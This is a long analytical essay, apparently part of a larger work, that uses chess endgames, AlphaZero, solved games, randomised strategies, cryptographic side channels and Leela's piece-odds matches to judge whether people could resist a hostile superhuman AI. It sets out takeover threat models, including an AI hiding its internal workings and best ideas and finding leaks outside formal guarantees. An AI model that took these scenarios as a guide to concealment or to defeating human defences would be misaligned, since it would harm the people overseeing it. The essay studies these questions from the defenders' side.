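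Rubery explains that this endgame usually looks easy because human defenders do not know how to make it difficult. Players had judged how safe the queen's advantage was by playing against opponents who defended badly. People may be making the same mistake in other domains, since almost all their experience of what is secure comes from human attackers. Browne could at least study and try again, still with the extra material.

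How much people can learn from perfect play varies even between similar endgames. Mednis (1991) used Belle to analyse a queen against a rook and knight, and a queen against a rook and bishop. People could easily understand the winning methods against the rook and knight, but winning against the rook and bishop required "awkward or even bizarre" sequences of moves. Belle played both endgames perfectly, so the difference came from the endgames.

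The long endgames do not fit well into the three grades. They involve no unknown law of nature, but seeing the winning moves does not make them understandable. There may be no short explanation. A database contains positions and results but no reasons, and even a much more intelligent player might have to calculate or look up the moves.

People do not need to understand why a move is right if they have a database of answers they can trust. In *Op1*, Lichess offers a database of some eight-piece chess endgames that anyone can use or download, although it takes up 63 tebibytes. With the right database, a beginner could hold a drawn endgame against any opponent. In a conflict with an AI, such a tool would help only if people already had it and it covered the domain where the AI attacked.

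### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn ideas from a program that plays much better than they do. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had found that AlphaZero's network nevertheless contained many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not already have.

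They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a pattern of activity inside the network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and an inferior one, and recorded the network's activity at each step *t* as *z⁺(t)* and *z⁻(t)*. They then searched for the simplest *v* that scored the preferred continuation at least as high throughout:

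minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers in *v* to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained this weaker version on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe those concepts better than patterns from human games.

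Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
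|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop further along the diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This apparent waste of time provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The idea is hard to find but easy enough to follow once someone points it out, which makes it a good example of an unfound move.

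*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Only four grandmasters took part, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles instead. The puzzles in the two tests may have differed in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves. The researchers had also selected concepts that another program could learn, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

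The grandmasters also had much better conditions for learning than people would have in a conflict. The researchers had access to AlphaZero's internal workings, chose the lessons and gave the grandmasters time to study. Even then, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the new puzzles. An AI fighting people would presumably try to hide its internal workings and its best ideas from them.

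### Could some ideas be beyond people altogether?

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. The physicist David Deutsch rejects this. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. He calls such beings universal explainers and guesses that every true AI would be one too.

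Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no such aid could provide, then part of the world has no explanation that people could ever reach, a claim he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he adds that even a specialised piece of brain must work by sending signals and adjusting chemicals, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and do the same job for somebody born without it.

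One objection, which Tessa makes in Yudkowsky's parable, is that running a program is not the same as understanding it. A commenter on the book passages replies to Deutsch's pencil example that a person who follows instructions in Chinese without knowing the language does not understand Chinese, even if the answers are perfect. This does not refute Deutsch's position, because he distinguishes explaining from mere computation, but it means that the power of computers is not enough to prove it. People might be able to run any program and still be unable to understand some things that other minds understand.

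The same commenter doubts he could have explained to himself as a small child how a branch of abstract algebra applies to semiconductors. The child could have carried out each logical operation but would have had no idea why he was doing it. This example partly supports Deutsch, since the child grew up and learned the subject. But that took years, and he could not have used the knowledge in the meantime.

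Patel questions whether people could expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch supposes. He also asks why, if everyone is a universal explainer, more than a fifth of American adults in one survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answers that most of them have the necessary brain but lack the knowledge or a reason to acquire it. Someone from a very different culture might have to learn many new ideas before quantum computing made sense. If he is right, people who could understand something in principle may still be far from understanding it in practice.

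If Deutsch is right, the medieval observer was a universal explainer too, but still could not have recognised the air conditioner. Deutsch's view therefore counts against the existence of ideas that people could never grasp, but not against strategies they would fail to recognise. The argument that people would lose depends only on such strategies. Deutsch answers the concern about differences in speed and memory by saying that people could use the same technology to think as fast as any machine. That would help in a conflict only if people had the technology, and had learned to use it, before the AI won.

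## When can greater intelligence win nothing more?

Even a superintelligence could not win at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategy. The game's nine squares can be filled in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, which is the amount by which it is possible to outperform the best humans in a domain.

In a few other contests, a weak player is also safe against every opponent. These contests are exceptions to the claim that a large enough advantage in capability always wins, so it matters how common they are outside games.

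### Games with a guaranteed result

Zermelo's theorem covers games like chess, in which two players have opposed interests, both see the whole position and nothing depends on chance. In any position, either White or Black can force a win, or both can guarantee at least a draw.

Suppose White cannot force a win from some position. If it is White's turn, every move must lead to another such position, because otherwise White could force a win. If it is Black's turn, at least one move must lead to such a position, because otherwise White could win whatever Black did. Black can therefore keep choosing moves that deny White a forced win, and never lose. By the same argument, White can avoid losing whenever Black cannot force a win.

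*Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) reports that Zermelo was more interested in how long a win could take. In 1913 he claimed that a player in a winning position never needs more moves than the game has positions. He argued that if the same position came up twice, the player could have won sooner by playing the later winning moves the first time. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected that this assumed the opponent would reply in the same way both times. Larson (2010), in *Zermelo 1913*, also judges Zermelo's arguments incomplete. László Kalmár repaired the proof soon after König's objection and stated the theorem in its modern form. In Kalmár's version, the safe strategy depends only on the current position, so a player who has it does not need to know anything about the opponent.

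The theorem proves that a safe strategy exists for at least one side, but gives no practical way to find it. In the board game Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but nobody knows how on large boards. The safe strategy may also be available only to the opponent. In Go-Moku, a game of lining up five stones, the first player can force a win, so a weak player who moves second has no protection against an opponent who knows how.

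Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, is a draw with perfect play. Playing either colour, their program can get at least a draw against any opponent. Even Marion Tinsley, whom they call the greatest player ever and who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, could not have beaten it.

The researchers first calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in that database. A forward search of roughly 10^14 positions was enough because proving that a player can draw requires considering all of the opponent's moves but only one adequate reply to each.

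A beginner who copied the program's moves would be as safe as the program, but only because of a great deal of earlier work. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at once at its peak. The proof does not always show how to win if the opponent makes a mistake.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw with perfect play. Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. Even if chess is a draw with perfect play, that doesn't help a grandmaster facing Stockfish, because nobody knows the full drawing strategy.

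### The ceiling in Connect Four

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid and try to get four in a row. A program called a solver can play the game perfectly, so researchers can measure how far any other program falls short.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used the AlphaZero method to train programs with neural networks of many sizes. Up to a point, playing strength grew as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) raised to the power 0.88, so each tenfold increase in parameters added 400 × 0.88 = 352 points to a program's Elo rating.

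The improvement stopped when the programs came within 10 points of the solver. A player 10 points behind has an expected score of about 48.6 percent, so even an infinitely intelligent player could gain almost nothing more against the solver than these programs did. Weaker programs had much more room to improve. One was almost 1,200 points below the solver, with an expected score of about one point in a thousand games. Several others never won a game against the solver and could not be rated from those games, so Neumann and Gros had to create weakened versions of the solver to measure them.

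When performance levels off, it has not necessarily reached a ceiling. Neumann and Gros also trained programs to play Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. A large network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can, so they concluded that the training had failed. In Connect Four, they could confirm the ceiling by comparing the programs with a perfect player. There is no perfect scientist or politician to compare people with, so if human performance in science or politics stops improving, it is hard to tell whether people have reached the limit or could still do better.

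The ceiling is also a limit on results against perfect play. A program that has reached it could still, like the imaginary Bot A, beat people more often by choosing moves they are likely to answer badly.

People can now remove even this danger in Connect Four by looking up the answers. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the result for every position. The table took 47 hours to produce on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory.

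### What a fair coin guarantees

A weak player can also be safe in games where the players move at the same time. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices together. One player, the matcher, wins a point if the choices are the same and loses a point if they differ.

| Matcher's choice | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1 | −1 |
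| Tails | −1 | +1 |
| Fair coin (average) | 0 | 0 |

In matching pennies, either player can break even on average by tossing a fair coin, whatever the opponent does. A superintelligence might predict every choice a person made deliberately, but it could not predict the coin without some information about the toss.

The guarantee applies to the average, and luck still affects the actual result. Over 100 rounds, the matcher's total will be between −20 and +20 about 95 percent of the time. If a single round decided who survived, the fair coin would still leave each player with a 50 percent chance of dying.

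John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value, and each player has a strategy, often a random one, that guarantees at least that value on average. But the value may be terrible for one side. Suppose a guard can watch only one of ten doors and an intruder picks one to enter. A guard who chooses at random will catch the intruder only one time in ten on average, but the intruder can't improve those odds by being cleverer, as they could if the guard followed a predictable routine.

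Randomised strategies can protect a player even in a complicated game with hidden cards. In 2015, researchers announced that a program called Cepheus had "essentially solved" a two-player form of poker, heads-up limit Texas hold'em. University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015) cites Michael Bowling, who led the work, as saying that a person could use the best possible strategy against Cepheus, without mistakes, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and still not be certain of having an edge after about 61 million hands. Cepheus still has flaws, but a more intelligent opponent would gain very little by finding them.

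### What happens without enough randomness

People are bad at producing random sequences in their heads, and a player may not have a coin to toss every round. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin 40 times, writes down the results and plays through that list repeatedly. An opponent who knows the length of the list can record the first 40 rounds and then predict every later one. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the opponent breaks even on average over the first 40 and wins the other 960.

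To do this, the opponent has to remember 40 choices. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out how much memory a player needs to exploit an opponent who has less. He modelled each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's next action, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the opponent did. A machine that repeats a list of 40 choices needs 40 states, one for each place in the list. Each player can pick a machine at random before the game, but the machine cannot make random choices once play begins.

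Let V be the value of a zero-sum game (one in which the players' gains and losses cancel out) when they play it once. Let V(n, m) be the value for the first player when the game repeats forever, the first player's machine has n states and the second player's has m. Ben-Porath's main theorem, which also appears in the abstract of the journal article *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), concerns a second player whose machine has Q(n) states, at least as many as the first player's:

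if ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows, then V(n, Q(n)) → V

The larger machine gains almost nothing unless its number of states grows roughly exponentially with n. When n is large, n² states are not enough, and neither are n^100. With 2^n states, the ratio is always ln 2, or about 0.69, so the theorem no longer rules out a significant gain for the larger machine.

Ben-Porath also showed that a sufficiently large machine can exploit a smaller one completely. If the smaller machine has n states, a machine with more than roughly e^(c·n·ln n) states, where c is a constant, can identify which machine it is facing and then play the best reply in every round. In matching pennies, the smaller machine's average result falls from 0 to −1, the same as losing every round. Ben-Porath's construction uses up to about 10^24 states to beat every ten-state machine in a two-choice game like matching pennies, because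 there are about 10^23 such machines.

In his proof of the main theorem, the smaller player protects itself by repeating a random string of actions in a cycle, as with the 40-choice list. This works if the opponent cannot store enough of the string. For example, a machine with 40² = 1,600 states can store less than 11 bits of information about the 40 choices.

The exponential threshold is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small amount of computer memory has a huge number of states. Forty bits, or five bytes, have 2^40 states, about 1.1 trillion. An opponent therefore needs a machine with over a trillion states to remember any possible 40-choice list, but a pocket calculator has enough memory to do it. The weaker player also has to store the list, but Ben-Porath's model doesn't count this storage because it treats the list as part of the machine's design. In practice, both players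 need about the same amount of storage, and an AI running in a data centre would have plenty.

The theorem also averages over an infinite number of rounds, so the rounds the larger machine spends learning do not affect its average. In a real contest, the weaker player could be safe if it used a random list too long to repeat before the contest ends.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ points per round on average. For example, if the player has fewer than 60 random bits for 100 rounds, the opponent can win at least 0.4 points per round on average.

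Suppose a player uses 20 random bits to generate choices for 1,000 rounds, and the opponent knows the procedure but not the bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Before each round, the opponent predicts the choice that most of the remaining sequences make for that round. If the prediction is wrong, the opponent can rule out at least half of the remaining sequences. After 20 wrong predictions, only the correct sequence remains, so the opponent makes at most 20 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

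With 200 random bits, the list would contain about 1.6 × 10^60 sequences, too many for any computer to go through. The opponent would need a shortcut, and whether such shortcuts always exist is a central unsolved question in cryptography.

### Cheap to defend, expensive to attack

In cryptography, a one-way function is a calculation that a computer can do quickly but that no feasible program can usually reverse. If such functions exist, a short random string is enough to generate a long sequence that no feasible program can distinguish from coin tosses. A player in matching pennies could then turn a few hundred coin tosses into enough moves for a very long match.

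Budinich and Fortnow proved that two players limited to feasible calculations can hold each other to nearly even results with very few random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that without one-way functions, a feasible program can also beat any player who has too little randomness in other repeated zero-sum games that call for random play. The paper leaves open how much the program could win.

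Secret keys show how large the defender's advantage could be. A person can make a 128-bit key by tossing a coin 128 times, which gives 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who can only try them one by one will have to try half of them on average, so each extra coin toss doubles the attacker's work. At a billion billion guesses per second, finding a 128-bit key would take about 5.4 trillion years on average, hundreds of times the age of the universe. An attacker a million times faster would still need 5.4 million years.

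This arithmetic is certain for an attacker who can only guess, but it is only a conjecture that the ciphers people use cannot be broken much faster. Cryptographers have searched hard for a much faster method without finding one, which is good evidence that human cryptographers will not easily find one, but weaker evidence about an AI that is much better at mathematics. Hubáček and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography. Even a proof that they exist would not show that any particular cipher with a 128-bit key is safe, because the definition only covers sufficiently long keys.

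One cipher, the one-time pad, does have a complete proof of secrecy. The sender combines each bit of a message with a fresh random bit shared only with the receiver. Any message of the same length could have produced the same encrypted text, so the text contains no information about the message except its length, and greater intelligence cannot recover the rest from it. The method requires one random bit for every bit of the message, just as a player in matching pennies needs one coin toss per round to be fully protected.

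### Leaks that the proof leaves out

All these guarantees depend on the rules in the mathematical model, and an opponent may be able to act outside them. The fair coin doesn't protect a player whose opponent has a hidden camera or has replaced the coin with a biased one. A checkers player with a perfect strategy can still lose to someone who tampers with the computer.

Timing attacks are a good historical example because the defenders had not thought of time as part of the problem. A cipher is a mathematical procedure, and cryptographers had mostly studied what an attacker could learn from its inputs and outputs. In the 1990s, they showed that an attacker could sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it, because some calculations took slightly longer depending on the key.

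An attacker can find a password in far fewer tries if the time taken to reject a guess reveals which letters are correct. Eight lower-case letters allow 26^8 passwords, or about 209 billion. Suppose a program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so the attacker can find that letter in at most 26 tries, then the second letter in the same way, and so on. All eight letters take at most 8 × 26 = 208 tries, although a real attacker would have to repeat many of them to get reliable timings.

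There are still 209 billion possible passwords, but the defender wrongly assumed that a rejected guess reveals only that the whole password was wrong. Programmers can fix this timing leak by making every check take the same time, but a computer's power use, heat and radio emissions might each also carry information about a key. A more intelligent attacker would probably be better at finding such leaks.

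These guarantees are still useful. An attacker who cannot break a cipher has to find a leak, steal the key or deceive someone who has it, and each of these can fail. Defenders can also make leaks rarer by using simpler machines and keeping them away from the attacker. But they cannot prove that a physical machine has no leaks, because a proof covers only the channels somebody included in the model.

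### What a real contest would need

People could have a guarantee like the one in checkers only if the contest had rules that their opponent could not break. Laws of nature can serve as such rules, but only if people know them well enough to describe everything the opponent could do. People would also have to start from a position that was not already lost, and either find a safe strategy in time or check one that somebody else supplied.

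A guarantee based on randomness needs enough random choices and a way to hide them until the opponent can no longer respond. The average result also has to be acceptable. People could accept a 50 percent chance of losing each of a thousand small contests, but not a 50 percent chance of extinction.

Above all, a game in which greater intelligence wins nothing more protects people only if that game decides the conflict. Suppose two groups coordinate their defence against an AI using one-time pads. If they keep the pads secret and never reuse them, the AI cannot work out what the messages say from the encrypted text, however intelligent it is. But it could still jam their radios or attack both groups without reading the messages.

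## How much material advantage makes up for a gap in skill?

People have no perfect strategy for a conflict with an AI, but they would probably start with far more money, machines and soldiers than the AI. Chess provides the best measurements of how well such resources make up for a lack of skill. Unequal players can have a closer game by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. If they score evenly with a handicap, that handicap makes up for the difference in their skill.

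Chess players count material in points, usually 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

### An amateur with an extra queen

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how large a handicap he needed to beat Stockfish 14. He used the strongest setting on the chess website Lichess, which gave the program one second per move. He estimated his rating at about 1100 and gave the program's as 3549. With equal pieces, he would have about one chance in 1.3 million under the Elo formula.

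| Stockfish starts without | Material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | lost 1 game in 10, won about 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | won 2 games in 4 |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | lost every game |

With an extra queen, he could blunder away a few pawns or even a piece and still be ahead. He avoided complicated positions and exchanged pieces whenever he could. An even exchange helps the side that is ahead, because the same lead becomes larger relative to what remains. His 39 points of material against the program's 30 were an advantage of 30 percent. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50 percent, and the program would have fewer pieces left for setting traps.

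The extra rook helped much less than the two bishops, although their usual values differ by only one point. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and the program usually won back most of its deficit before he could use his rook. Resources in a real conflict can also become useful too late. A country's car factories would be no help in a war that ended before they could switch to making weapons.

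titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. As titotal quotes him, he thought the details of such a fight were not worth discussing because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish could beat him without its queen, and it couldn't. He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage of that size. A less intelligent AI under human control might also defeat a more intelligent one.

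The experiment refutes the claim that the more skilful side wins regardless of each side's resources. As titotal acknowledges, it doesn't show how large an advantage people would need against an AI. It was also a poor measure of how well a superhuman player can do without a queen, because nobody had designed Stockfish to play without one.

### Why Stockfish wastes its chances

Stockfish rates a move by looking for the opponent's best reply, then its own best answer to that reply, and so on. This makes sense between evenly matched players, since a strong opponent will probably spot a trap. But a program that starts without its queen is losing after every possible move if the opponent plays perfectly, so its ratings can only identify the move that loses by the least.

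Suppose a losing program can choose between two moves. A quiet move leaves it 5 points behind, lets its human opponent safely exchange pieces, and wins 5 percent of games. A tricky move leaves the human only one good reply, which would put the program 7 points behind. The human misses that reply 30 percent of the time. The program wins 60 percent of games if the human misses it and 1 percent if the human finds it, so the tricky move wins about 19 percent of games overall (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 1).

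A program that chooses its move by assuming perfect replies will play the quiet move, because that leaves it 5 points behind instead of 7. It would win almost four times as often by predicting human replies and playing the tricky move.

Stockfish also had little relevant practice. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* shared the concern that developers do not really train chess programs on games with unequal material, and said that a proper study would at least retrain a program for the purpose. (Even in normal chess, Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions that people find easy, as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out.)

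### Programs trained against human mistakes

Volunteers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program, for odds games. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. The results got worse as they removed more of its pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the program sometimes played as though its missing bishops were still on the board.

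The volunteers then retrained Leela's neural network on odds games. Each new network typically learned from between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Training from scratch would have taken millions, but the volunteers started from a network that was already strong. In each game, Leela played without one or more pieces against another network that imitated human play, and the two never switched sides. The retrained network therefore learned how to play from behind and which moves a human was likely to make.

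A deep search can undo this training. If the program examines a trap for long enough, it finds the reply that defeats it and rejects the trap, even though a human would probably have missed that reply. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recalls that the program used to play worse if it searched beyond about 1,000 steps. In early 2025, the developers introduced search contempt, a method in which the program keeps using the network's original forecast of human moves for the opponent's turns, however deeply it searches. They later combined this with some ordinary searching to keep the program from blundering.

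Only part of the improvement comes from exploiting human mistakes. Kaufman points out that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He says the odds versions also do clearly better than normal programs against conventional chess engines, though probably by a smaller margin than against humans. So part of Stockfish's weakness was that it played poorly from behind.

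### How grandmasters fared

In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat the first version of Leela's knight-odds program 7–3. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) reports that he prepared by playing through more than 250 of the program's games and set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. He lost only two games, both after he had shortened the time limit himself to make the match more even.

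By November 2024, the retrained program had beaten the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the match was unofficial and that each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game, drew seven and lost six at the same handicap. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) attributes the change since Navara's match to the retrained network. The time limits in the two matches differed, and Liang may not have prepared as thoroughly as Navara. Still, Liang lost clearly with an extra knight only nine months after Navara, a player of about the same strength, had won comfortably.

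Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at blitz (chess with only a few minutes per player), did even worse, losing 14–2 at knight odds with one win and two draws (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other players ranked in the world's top 50 had won none of their 80 games against the same version and scored 4 percent. At rook odds, Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5, although he moved first in eight of the 14 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the larger handicap to help him more.

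The largest test at slow speeds took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela gave rook odds to players rated 1900 to 2463. The players had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, competed for prize money, and mostly used real boards at a chess club, which ruled out secret help from a computer. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

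Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on Stockfish's evaluation of their moves. No human in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The losers rarely made obvious blunders. Leela gradually reduced its deficit in complicated positions until one serious error by the human made the game close, and then usually won as the human made further small errors. The five human winners simplified into endgames they could win.

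Leela avoided defeat in 26 of the 31 games, or 84 percent, but won only 58 percent, so the Jerusalem players were not outmatched if judged by Leela's wins. The top players at knight odds in blitz clearly were outmatched, since they scored 4 percent without a win and so lost more than 90 percent of their games.

In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo reported five draws and nine losses in 14 blitz games at the same handicap. In at least two of the draws, he simply closed the position and moved his king back and forth until the game ended. People in a conflict with an AI might be satisfied with a similar deadlock if the AI could not improve its position in the meantime.

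### The price of a queen has gone up

Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the program performed at a rating of about 1800 on Lichess when the team first offered games at queen odds. In December 2024, the team put the rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on how long the human had to think. On Lichess, titotal was rated 1600 in 15-minute-style games, so his expected score against an opponent rated 2000 would be about 9 percent, though he had won about 90 percent of his games against Stockfish at the same handicap. A year later, the team estimated that a person needed to be nearly as good as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz.

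In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games when it started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. After more than 400 further games, Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best result was International Master Felix Xie's 32–25 loss.

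Leela often blocked the position so that its opponent could make progress only by giving back material. People needed more than 70 moves on average to win, and by then they had very few seconds left. Kaufman's next challenge removed both of Leela's knights, which he considered a slightly larger handicap, and gave players three minutes with no extra time. He thought winning would probably take another player of Xiong's strength.

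At the time of titotal's experiment, people underestimated how much a player could achieve without a queen, because they had never seen anyone play such positions as well as the programs in these matches did. Nobody knows how close the current programs are to the limit of what is possible from these positions. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a program could improve further by studying an individual opponent's past games and predicting that person's mistakes.

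### A piece is worth more to a stronger player

In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated how large a rating gap an extra knight makes up for between human players.

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Gap made up by a knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman puts the figure at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about as good as an International Master, and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so a lead of one piece doesn't last long. titotal's father, a tournament player, could beat him at queen odds when titotal was a child, but Stockfish could not beat him with the same handicap when he was an adult, because by then he knew how to use the advantage.

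These estimates give another reason to doubt that Stockfish played well without its queen. By titotal's calculation, the extra queen let him perform at a rating of about 3900, which would make it worth 2,800 points to a player rated 1100. Kaufman's table suggests that a knight is worth only 200 to 300 points to such a player, and a queen is worth about three times as much as a knight. Elo ratings are unreliable across such a large gap, but the difference is too great for that to explain all of it.

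The Leela team uses a simpler rule to compare its handicaps: each point of material changes the program's performance by about 70 rating points. It values a pair of bishops at 7 points and a rook at 4.6. These values fit titotal's results better than the usual ones, under which two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. After Jerusalem, Kaufman reduced the rook to about 4, close to a knight's 3, because the usual values come from endgames and matter less at the start of a game.

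If Kaufman's pattern holds outside chess, people would benefit most from their resources in domains they understand well. An army with many more tanks than its enemy knows roughly how to use them in a tank battle. In an unfamiliar domain, such as a conflict fought with new kinds of biological technology, people could be like the eight-year-old, with more laboratories than their opponent but little idea how to use them to win.

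### What more time to think is worth

A longer time limit gives only the human more time, because Leela replies quickly in any case. To measure the effect, Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

| Games | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 2714 | 39, 11 and 9 | 2909 |
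| Slow | 2166 | 18, 8 and 5 | 2321 |

A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score equals their actual score. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 percent. Under the Elo formula, a player expected to score 71 percent is rated 155 points above the opposition, so Leela's performance rating was 2166 + 155 = 2321. The blitz figure is 588 points higher, which Kaufman rounds to 600.

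But the two sets of games had different opponents. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so Leela's true performance there was probably higher. Against opponents rated at least 2150, it performed at 2417, which would reduce the difference to about 490 points. With only 31 games, chance could also move the slow-game figure by about 100 points in either direction.

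Kaufman notes that standard estimates put the difference between blitz and slow chess at around 500 rating points, and suggests that it is larger in odds games. The evidence for that is weak given this much uncertainty, but a difference of several hundred points is believable. He estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would have an even match at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If so, a grandmaster rated 2800 would score about 76 percent in slow games with an extra knight, whereas players of roughly that strength scored 4 percent in blitz.

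A match in January 2025 lends this some support. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela at knight odds, with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds per move. He won, although his rating of 2473 was well below Liang's and Nakamura's. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, still thought the score was close enough to show that Leela could soon beat grandmasters in slow matches.

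### How far to trust the online results

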